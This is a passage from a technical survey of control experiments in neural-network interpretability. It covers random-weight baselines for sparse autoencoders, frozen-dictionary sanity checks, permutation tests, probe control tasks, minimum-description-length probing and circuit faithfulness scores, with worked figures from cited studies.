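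| Random token embeddings | Any link between a token and its vector | All the trained layers |

The main metric was automated interpretability. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. The model then reads other passages with some tokens marked, and uses the description to judge whether the feature is active on those tokens. The score is the AUROC of these judgments, averaged over 100 features from each SAE.

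In the largest model, the trained version and the three versions with random weights had overlapping scores. Only the version with random token embeddings was close to chance. Two measures of how well the SAE reproduces the activations, explained variance and cosine similarity, showed broadly the same pattern. Another common metric compares the model's prediction error when it runs on the SAE's output with its error when those activations are set to zero. This metric makes little sense for a random network, which predicts text badly in any case.

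The overlap was weaker in small models, where random networks scored relatively low. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues got similar results with ten times as much training text and with other dictionary sizes, but they ran these checks on only a few of the smaller models. They also measured variation between seeds only for the 70-million-parameter model, so the closest match, which was in the largest model, has the least replication.

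### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected random networks to yield simpler features, and the examples support this. In versions of the largest model with redrawn weights, one feature responded to the word "small" and another to "tasks". In the trained model, a feature in layer 8 responded to "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

To measure this difference, they took the passages that activated each feature most and calculated the share p_t of its total activation that fell on each distinct token t. The token entropy is

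H = −Σ p_t log p_t

A feature that responds only to the token "tasks" has zero entropy, while one that responds to many different tokens has high entropy. Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in the trained models but stayed low in the versions with random weights.

Token entropy did better than the standard metrics because it measures whether a feature responds to a range of different words, and random layers do not seem to produce such features. The interpretability score is high for any pattern that is easy to describe, even one as simple as "the word *tasks*".

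However, entropy fails as a metric on its own, because it was also high in the version with random token embeddings. In that version, a token gets a new vector each time it appears, so no feature can follow a particular word, and activity spreads over many tokens without any pattern. High entropy can therefore indicate either an abstract concept or noise. Entropy works better in combination with interpretability scores, because only the trained model had features that scored high on both.

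This combination is promising, but Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. The combination would also miss some learned features, since representing a single word may be useful for a trained network's task.

### Why random networks give readable features

A random network still receives real text. Suppose that an input vector x is a mixture of a few active features out of a large set, so that

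x = Dz + noise

where z lists how active each feature is, with most entries at zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Multiplying by W changes the feature directions from D to WD, but the same few features are active. An SAE trained on the output could recover these features, even though W has learned nothing.

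Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks add sparse structure of their own. When they passed unstructured Gaussian noise through a small random network, an SAE could describe the output almost as sparsely as when the input had real sparse features. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

Results from chess suggest that the difference between SAE results on trained and random networks depends heavily on the input. In earlier work on networks that model chess games, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Text already suits an SAE before a network processes it, because words are close to concepts and most words are rare. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the same way.

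The description "responds to the word *tasks*" is true of the feature in the random network, so a high score for it is not a mistake. But the score is not evidence that training created the feature. Heap and colleagues conclude only that high average scores do not show that SAEs have learned something from trained networks. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from them.

### The reply from SAEBench

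*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a set of eight evaluations for SAEs, offers a more favourable comparison. A March 2025 update applied the evaluations to SAEs from trained and random versions of Pythia-1B, and those from the trained model generally scored significantly higher. The exception was targeted probe perturbation, which ablates the features most relevant to one category and checks whether a probe for that category loses more accuracy than probes for the others.

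Heap and colleagues also tested Pythia-1B, but SAEBench includes more tasks that depend on what the network has learned. For example, one tests whether a few features can identify a person's profession from a biography. A trained network probably represents professions more clearly than a random one, so any reasonable SAE would score higher on the trained network. The metric is therefore sensitive to training, but a higher score does not show that the SAE's individual features are the ones the network uses.

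Karvonen and colleagues urge caution for a related reason. Most of their metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same network. Targeted probe perturbation measures changes in accuracy, and probes start from a much lower accuracy on the random network than on the trained one, so the scores for the two networks are not really comparable.

This defence of the metrics is reasonable, because a score could rank SAEs correctly on one network without distinguishing a trained network from a random one. But it does not justify citing a high score as evidence of learned features, and it may not fully answer the concerns about automated interpretability either. When Heap and colleagues trained very small dictionaries on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many features as dimensions, the reconstructions were clearly worse but the interpretability scores hardly changed. The scores did fall in later layers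 when the team trained the SAEs on far too little text, so they can be used to detect some bad SAEs.

### Randomizing the dictionary

Researchers can also leave the network alone and randomize part of the tool. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which holds a direction for each feature and adds up the active ones:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

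Here x is the original activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, and f sets most entries of z to zero.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines by restricting what an SAE could learn:

- The frozen decoder keeps random feature directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder weights, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
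- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, but the cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

They trained all of these on 500 million tokens, using activations from two open-weight language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In their summary, the baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On sparse probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept, the baselines scored 0.69 against 0.72. On causal editing, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. The editing test changes features to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that related facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.

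These figures use the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline achieved all of them. The table averages results over three seeds for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
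| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing result is the most damaging to the metric. Guessing gives 0.50, so the frozen decoder scored 0.19 above chance, compared with 0.22 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary explains this, because some of its 73,728 features will match a concept by accident, as voxels did in the salmon study.

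The word "match" in the paper's abstract is too strong for the full results, though. Across all the models and baselines, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. They were better in all 30 on explained variance. Some of these comparisons use weaker versions of the baselines, which favors the trained SAEs. But each comparison had only three seeds, so a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

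### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, but it is also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature of the network has almost no chance, less than one in 10³¹⁵, of lying within the permitted range of any of the random directions. The calculation is right, but an SAE direction can be useful without pointing almost exactly at a feature. A direction w that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start r can be written as

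w = 0.8r + 0.6v

where v is any unit vector at right angles to r. Training is free to choose v. If it chooses the direction of a real feature, w has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so 0.6 is a very strong alignment. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a lot about the network.

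Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95. The causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These small drops support their argument, but even this limit allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a chosen feature. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner null model for the claim that an SAE has learned meaningful directions. It scored 0.55 on causal editing, well below the trained SAE's 0.72, so the metric detected learning in this setting.

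In the other two settings, a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama, the baselines again came close to the trained SAEs on causal editing. This comparison is not very informative, because the trained SAEs barely beat an edit that does nothing and so failed the positive control. The final score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score zero on the first and close to one on the second, for an average of about 0.5. All the scores were between 0.48 and 0.54. One frozen decoder for Llama had an explained variance of zero and still scored 0.485, while the trained SAEs scored about 0.53.

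### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each example by adding together about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct number of features and sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

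When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which allows the same number of active features for every example, recovered 99.9%. TopK is an important positive control because its result shows that the task was solvable and that the failures were specific to the other three types.

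In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. SAEs with about the same explained variance therefore differed about fivefold in how many features they recovered. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real language models, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one.

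These results are good evidence against using reconstruction as a sign that an SAE has found the right features. They are weaker evidence about how many features SAEs find in practice, because the artificial features were independent of each other and real ones are not.

### Reproducibility against random dictionaries

If an SAE finds features that belong to the network, a second SAE with a different seed should find many of the same ones. Researchers usually check this by taking each direction in one dictionary and finding the most similar direction in the other. But two random dictionaries also match to some extent, because each direction has thousands of candidates. For F random directions in d dimensions, the average best match is a little under

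√(2 ln F / d)

The similarity expected by chance is about 0.40 for the artificial data above and about 0.10 for the Gemma dictionaries. A similarity of 0.35 would therefore be no better than chance for the artificial data but far above chance for the Gemma dictionaries.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports every stability score against the value for random dictionaries. In short training runs, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries trained from different seeds was within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training made the feature directions more similar across seeds, but agreement about when features were active and what they did lagged behind. A developer who stopped training when the reconstruction error levelled off might have a dictionary that another seed would not reproduce.

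The shape of a dictionary can affect other measurements too. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) examines leverage, which measures how far a feature's direction stands apart from the rest of the dictionary. The average leverage is always d/F, or 1/32 for the Gemma dictionaries, whether the dictionary is learned or random. The paper therefore compares released dictionaries from five model families with random ones of the same shape. This takes only seconds per dictionary because it needs no activations. One drawback is that the comparison includes features that never become active, which have no effect on what the SAE does.

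A result can beat a random control without being reproducible across seeds. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 dictionaries by pushing a network's activations along the dictionary directions and measuring how much of an intended effect this recovered. All 15 beat random pushes of the same size, which recovered 13.4%. But changing only the seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points, more than the random control's score. Comparing two types of dictionary with one seed each would therefore be weak evidence about which type is better.

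### From a comparison to a p-value

Random networks differ from one another, so a trained network might beat one of them by luck. Méloux and colleagues propose a standard statistical test to deal with this. Researchers apply the same method to B random networks and count how many of them, b, score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

The added ones count the trained network as part of the group. If it were no different from the random networks, it would be equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of ranking first would be 1 in B + 1.

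With 19 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. A p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 random networks, since testing on more text cannot lower the minimum p-value.

The number of random networks limits how small the p-value can be, which matters more when researchers test many layers. With 12 layers, the simplest correction for multiple comparisons divides the threshold of 0.05 by 12, and the trained network would have to beat at least 239 random ones. Researchers can use fewer random networks if they compare only each network's best score across all its layers. Twenty are then enough for a single test at the 0.05 level, but this test cannot show which layers are responsible.

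### The randomized-BERT test

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on BERT, an early transformer from Google, comparing it with 20 randomly reinitialized copies. They first trained linear probes to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, using the average activation in each layer for 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. The later layers did trend that way.

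This does not mean that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. With 20 copies, a result is significant only if the trained network beats every one of them, because a single tie or loss raises the p-value to 2/21, or 0.095. The random copies are also hard to beat on this task. Each copy turns the same word into similar activations every time, so the average over a sentence still depends on which words it contains. A probe can therefore pick out words such as "awful" or "superb" even in an untrained network, which makes guessing the wrong baseline for a claim about what BERT had learned.

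The second task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only the middle layers of the trained BERT did significantly better than the random copies, and their advantage was much smaller than it had been over guessing. This shows that the test can confirm a finding as well as rule one out.

For the third task, Méloux and colleagues used Pythia-160M and tested whether a probe could read the coordinates of places from their names. They randomized the layers but kept the learned embeddings, which already contained some information about location. This null model suits the claim that the trained layers represent location better than the embeddings do, and the final layers of the trained model clearly outperformed it. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Méloux and colleagues write that random layers made the coordinates harder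 to read, but they report a higher R² (the share of variance explained) after those layers (0.38) than for the embeddings alone (0.12).

Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random network "a very low bar", which several incompatible explanations can all clear, as they do for circuits. They suggest other null models, including random rotations of the activations. A rotation scrambles the individual units but preserves the distances between activations. It could therefore test the claim that single units represent concepts, but not a linear probe, which would perform equally well before and after the rotation.

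A network that has learned only part of what a normal model learns would be a stricter control than one with random weights. For example, researchers could train a language model on text with the words of each sentence in random order. It would learn which words are common and which occur together, but very little grammar. If an SAE found equally convincing "grammar" features in this model and in one trained on normal text, those features would probably reflect vocabulary, even if they scored much better than features from a network with random weights.

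## Controls for probes

In the previous section, probes could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones even in copies of BERT with random weights. Probes are prone to this because they are trained classifiers themselves. A probe's accuracy depends on the activations, on what it learns from its training examples, and on how researchers chose those examples. A probe can therefore score well even if the network has not computed the property being probed.

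| How the probe succeeds | Example | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| It memorizes | It recognizes each word and stores a part of speech for it | Random labels that a probe can only memorize |
| The input already gives the answer away | Words such as "superb" identify a favourable review | The same probe on the raw input or on a random network |
| It reads a correlated property | It detects how common a word is, which is related to its part of speech | Labels shuffled only among examples that share the correlated property |

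These controls catch different problems. For example, a probe that detects how common a word is would still pass the control for memorization, because it would do badly on random labels.

### Random labels for words

The best-known control for memorization comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers above a layer of fixed word vectors. Their probes read the activation for one word and predicted its part of speech from 45 possible tags. The control works as follows:

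1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random, following the real frequencies of the tags.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these control labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

For example, "run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run". If the control task randomly assigns the tag "adjective" to "run", it labels both occurrences as adjectives. This tag doesn't follow from any rule of English, so the probe has to identify the word from its activation and memorize the tag. The memorized tag is also correct in new sentences, because the control task labels "run" as an adjective there too.

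The table gives accuracy in per cent on ELMo's first recurrent layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Compared with the linear probe, the large hidden layer raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the control tags, so the small gain on the real tags could easily come from memorization. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a common way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

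Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on, such as the verb that goes with a subject. In the control task, a randomly chosen rule for each word linked it to itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. This does not mean that the probe had memorized the real answers, because a fixed rule for each word would not find the right verb in a new sentence. Control accuracy measures how much a probe can memorize, which may be far more than it needed to memorize for the real task.

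### Random controls that are easy to pass

As a simpler control, many papers shuffle the labels across all the examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used probes to sort a language model's activations into three classes by the evidence the model had been given. Accuracy was between 69% and 91% in 13 models with the real labels and averaged 33% with shuffled ones, the same as guessing.

A probe trained on ordinary shuffled labels is almost certain to score at chance on the test set, even if it memorized every training label, because nothing it learned from the training examples applies to new ones. This control can reveal a mistake such as test examples leaking into the training set, but it does not measure the probe's capacity to memorize. Hewitt and Liang's control does measure it, because each word gets a fixed random label, which a probe can memorize in training and apply when the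 same word recurs in the test set.

Another control keeps the labels and replaces the probe's direction with a random one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for probes that separate test prompts from ordinary use. The trained probes had an AUROC of at least 0.7, while random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer of six models.

Random directions average an AUROC of 0.5 on any data, because reversing a direction changes an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.3 and both directions are equally likely. Their spread determines how unusual a probe's score is. If their standard deviation is 0.02, a score of 0.70 is ten standard deviations above the average, but if it is 0.10, the same score is only two above. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) divides by the spread of each control because its random-label and random-direction controls differed more in spread than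 in average.

Even if the scores of random directions cluster tightly, a probe that beats them may be detecting a property that is only correlated with the intended one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the test prompts came from a benchmark and the ordinary ones from a collection of user chats, so a probe that detected the benchmark's style would also beat random directions.

### Should probes be simple?

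Control tasks are usually taken as a reason to prefer simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue for the opposite in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*.

Part of their criticism is that the control task removes ambiguity, since "love" must be a noun everywhere or a verb everywhere, and so doesn't resemble natural language. The best possible solution to the task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. They argue that choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing, even though knowing a language requires memorizing a great deal, most obviously its words.

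Their deeper objection is about what a probe measures. They define the goal as estimating the mutual information between the tag T and the activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss on new data can't be lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error, so H(T) minus the loss gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the tag. A probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound, so by this argument researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex.

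If no two sentences produce the same activations, then the activations determine the sentence and contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Under this definition, a perfect probe would then measure a fact about the language and nothing about the network.

The argument is correct, but it counts against mutual information as a measure of what a network has learned. A random network would also almost never give two sentences identical activations, so by this measure its activations would contain as much information about grammar as a trained network's. Researchers usually want to know how easily a property can be read from the activations, and measuring that requires some limit on the probe. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction matters and ask for a rigorous definition of it. Later work has made some progress. According to *Probe with Participation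 Trophies* (2026), a 2021 study measured what a representation adds to a baseline for a specified family of probes.

Pimentel and colleagues also propose a baseline that replaces each activation with a fixed vector for the word, which removes the context. They call the difference in information the gain. For English parts of speech, 0.23 bits of uncertainty remained with activations from a multilingual version of BERT, compared with 0.39 bits with fixed word vectors. The gain was 0.16 bits, or about 4% of the original 3.61 bits of uncertainty. BERT's gain for parts of speech was positive in only five of eleven languages. For the type of grammatical link between two words, which depends more on context, the gain was positive in all eleven and largest in English, at 12%.

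Some of the estimated gains for parts of speech were negative, although the true gain cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. Their estimates therefore also depend on how easily a probe can extract the information.

### Control accuracy on a random network

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with all its weights reset. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should be the same on both.

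| Probe | Trained: real | Trained: control | Random: real | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy fell for every method. To solve the control task, a probe has to identify the word, and some activations make this easier than others. This difference matters for the prompting method, which trains a short series of vectors placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself produces the label. Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points, but did best on the random-network test because it learned almost nothing from the random copy beyond the most common tag.

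When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's recurrent layers with an untrained one but kept the learned word vectors, a linear probe reached 75.7% accuracy on the control task, higher than on either trained layer. An untrained layer over good word vectors seems to leave word identity easier to read than a trained layer does.

Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same activations, because comparisons between layers are harder to interpret. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second recurrent layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). It was more selective only because its control accuracy was lower, which may show only that words are harder to identify in the second layer. Hewitt and Liang give this as a reason not to conclude that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Reporting task accuracy and control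 accuracy, instead of only the difference, lets readers see which one changed.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) directly measures how easily labels can be extracted from activations. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. If the activations are closely related to the labels in a simple way, a short message is enough.

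One version, the online code, needs only ordinary probes:

1. Send the labels of the first 0.1% of the examples without using the activations. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Train a probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Repeat with larger blocks until all the labels have been sent.

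A label takes one bit to encode if the probe gives it a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.014 bits at 0.99. A probe that becomes accurate after a few examples therefore produces a much shorter code than one that needs most of the data, because it makes fewer mistakes along the way. The other version, the variational code, also counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and gave similar results.

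For ELMo, Voita and Titov used a probe with two hidden layers and the same control task. Layer 0 holds the fixed word vectors.

| Layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Kilobits: real | Kilobits: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the description length was much shorter for the real tags. This is probably because words with similar vectors often share a real tag, so the probe can learn the tags of many words from a few examples, while it has to learn each word's random tag separately. Description length was also more stable across probe designs. At layer 0, accuracy ranked the two sets of tags in the wrong order for eight of the ten designs, and description length for none.

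A short description length shows that a property is easy to read from the activations, but not where that regularity comes from. Sending the real tags took about one-thirtieth as many bits with layer 0 as without any activations, although that layer contains no context. Researchers therefore still need a baseline to find out whether the network made the property easy to read.

### What the input gives away

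One such baseline is a random encoder, which applies the randomized networks from the previous section to probing. The outcome depends heavily on which weights researchers randomize.

Voita and Titov kept ELMo's learned word vectors and randomized the layers above them. On a larger set of texts, a probe for parts of speech was 97.8% accurate on the first trained layer, 95.7% on the random one and 91.3% on the word vectors alone. The description lengths, in the same order, were 192, 294 and 462 kilobits. The random layer therefore saved 168 kilobits compared with the word vectors, or 62% of the trained layer's saving, although Voita and Titov write that the random network gained at most half as much from context as the trained one. Random layers still mix in information from neighbouring words, which a probe can use.

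When Li and colleagues reset every weight in GPT-2, including the word vectors, probe accuracy with hidden layers fell from 94.0% to 47.9%. The two studies are not directly comparable because Li and colleagues used a different network and trained each probe for only one pass through the data. Both baselines are legitimate, but resetting every weight tests the effect of training the whole network rather than just the later layers.

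The way researchers collect examples can reveal their labels. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) studies probes for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model sees test questions during training. The probe learns to separate questions the model may have seen from questions it has not, and it will use any difference between the two sets. On several popular datasets, the two sets come from different periods, and a classifier with no access to the model can separate them by topic and style.

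Braun reviews an earlier contamination probe that had an AUROC of 0.70 on a dataset of this kind. On deliberately contaminated models, where both sets came from the same source, its AUROC was only 0.54 and 0.52. The models also differed, but the drop suggests that much of the original score came from the dates.

Braun therefore recommends a control that combines random labels with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from the surface differences between the sets. Subtracting the classifier baseline proved difficult because its estimate is noisy. Across different random splits of the data, the estimate's standard deviation was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the null distribution. Treating the baseline as exact can therefore make noise look like a real effect. When Braun accounted for the variation between splits, the p-value of the only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

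### Shuffling labels within positions

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) designed a control for a correlated property. They studied two open-weight language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as the models wrote out their reasoning. At each token, they copied the model's internal state into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer, and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of the states were recovering in Llama and 28% in Qwen.

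For each of 25 tasks, they then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the state and tested it on questions not used in training. The mean AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

Position could explain such a result, because earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe that worked out how far the reasoning had progressed could predict success without detecting anything specific to the state. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls:

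- The origin control gives every state at the same position one fixed random label. It is Hewitt and Liang's control with positions in place of words.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

Suppose that 10 of the 50 states at position 40 are recovering. A within-position shuffle keeps the count at 10 but assigns the recoveries to random questions. A probe can then learn only that position 40 has a 20% success rate, so its AUROC measures how much position alone explains.

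The within-position control probes did only slightly better than chance, with a mean AUROC of about 0.55 in Llama and 0.53 in Qwen, which left a mean selectivity of 0.284 and 0.263. Selectivity against the origin control was lower, at 0.221 and 0.197, because positions with fixed random labels are easier to tell apart than positions with slightly different success rates. The within-position control is more relevant because it preserves the real relationship between position and success.

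All 50 probes had positive within-position selectivity, but the Qwen probe for a task about judging causes had a selectivity of only 0.04, which is less than the variation between its test folds. Its AUROC was 0.52.

The control rules out position as an explanation for the probe's performance, but not other properties that vary among states at the same position. States from easier questions may recover the answer more often at every position, so a probe could score well by detecting easy questions. The shuffle also breaks the link between a question's difficulty and whether its states recover the answer, so such a probe would look selective. Calculating the AUROC separately within each question would test for this. The token might also matter if, for example, states at numbers recover the answer more often than states at punctuation.

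*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a related shuffle for networks that track a changing quantity through a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd. It swaps whole series of labels between sequences, which preserves both how the labels vary with position and how each label follows from the last. Control accuracy stayed at the level achievable from position alone, between 18% and 50% depending on the task, while the real probes scored at least 94%.

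### A probe that finds little

Controls are also necessary when a probe does badly. *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) studied a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Before answering, the model produces several latent states, which are internal vectors trained to resemble the relevant part of the image. Across five versions of the model, those with closer resemblance tended to be less accurate, although developers often take this resemblance as a sign of quality.

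Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the correct option, A to D, for 191 questions, to see whether the latent states contained the answer. The probes scored between 49% and 69% on the state from which the model produces its answer, and between 33% and 42% on the last latent state.

The first result is a positive control for the second because it shows that this kind of probe can find the answer with so few examples. The second should be compared with a baseline of 37%, the score from always answering A, which was correct for 71 of the 191 questions. Zhang and colleagues give chance as 25%, which makes the latent states look more informative than they are. Four of the five versions scored below 37%, and the fifth exceeded it by little more than its standard error.

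Their random-label control is less convincing. They assigned each question a random letter, but each question occurs only once, so memorized letters cannot help with new questions and the expected accuracy is 25%. They also report selectivity below 10 points at the latent states in every version, so the control for the version that scored 42% would have had to reach about 32%, which is surprisingly high for random letters. Shuffling the real answers many times would have kept their frequencies and shown how much the control varies by chance.

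The main conclusion still seems right, but it applies only to linear probes. A more complex probe might detect an answer that the linear ones missed, although 191 questions would be too few to train it well.

### Choosing a control

The choice of control depends on what else could explain a probe's high score. If the probe could have memorized the words, the control should give each word a random label and keep that label in the test set. If the words alone could be enough to predict the label, the probe should be compared with one trained on fixed word vectors, and a claim about what the later layers learned also needs a comparison with random layers above those vectors. If a known correlate such as position, length or date could explain the score, the control should shuffle labels within groups that share its value. Description length is a better measure than accuracy or selectivity for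 claims that one layer makes a property easier to read than another. A claim that a property is absent needs a positive control and the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

Most claims based on probes have several plausible alternative explanations, so they need several controls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends control tasks as standard practice, along with using the simplest adequate probe and checking that results hold across seeds and data splits.

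### Whether the network uses the property

A probe that passes all these controls shows that the property can be read from the activations, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that a state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* cites a 2021 finding that networks encode properties their task does not require. A monitor that only has to flag certain inputs can still rely on information the network never uses, as long as that information remains readable.

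Claims about how a network reaches its answers require evidence that the network uses the information a probe reads. That evidence has to come from changing the activations, for example by removing the direction the probe has found. Mehrafarin and Konstas' results show that a probe's success can be a poor guide to use. Within each task, their probes could usually separate recovering states from failed ones on new questions, so the difference was partly shared between questions. But when they built one direction per task from the same two groups of states and turned the model's state towards it, accuracy stayed at 46% in Llama and fell from 52% to 50% in Qwen. Directions built separately for each question, using its correct answer to label the states, raised accuracy to 85% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

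## Controls for circuits and ablations

Unlike a probe, an ablation can show that a network uses a part. But ablations need controls too, because they put the network into a state that may never occur in normal use, and some of the damage may come from that state rather than from the loss of the part.

Researchers who study circuits usually treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge means that one node takes the output of another as input. Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient by keeping the signals on its edges and replacing those on all other edges. They test whether it is necessary by doing the reverse.

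### Faithfulness

A standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). After "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure how much of this ability a circuit preserves with a faithfulness score, commonly

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, such as accuracy. M is the whole network, C is the circuit with everything else replaced, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced.

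Suppose a network always picks the right one of two names, but picks correctly only half the time when every signal is replaced. A proposed circuit with half of the network's edges is 90% accurate, so its faithfulness is (90 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 80%. Random circuits of the same size average 80% accuracy, and therefore 60% faithfulness, because circuits this large include many useful edges by chance. The proposed circuit closes only half of the gap between the average random circuit and the full network. As with random probe directions, whether that is remarkable depends on how much the random circuits vary.

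A circuit's score also depends on how researchers average over prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between averaging each prompt's ratio of circuit effect to full-network effect and dividing the summed circuit effects by the summed network effects. Suppose the full network's effect is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's effects are 3.6 and −0.1. The separate ratios are 0.9 and −1, which average −0.05, but the ratio of the sums is 3.5/4.1, or 0.85. The paper treats the poor scores on prompts with small effects as an artifact of the metric, which is reasonable here. But the ratio of the sums can hide real failures on individual prompts, so reporting both is safer.

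A score can also be negative when an intervention lowers performance below that of the fully corrupted network. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports negative scores instead of setting them to zero, because a circuit that pushes the network towards wrong answers is different from one that does nothing.

### Random circuits of the same size

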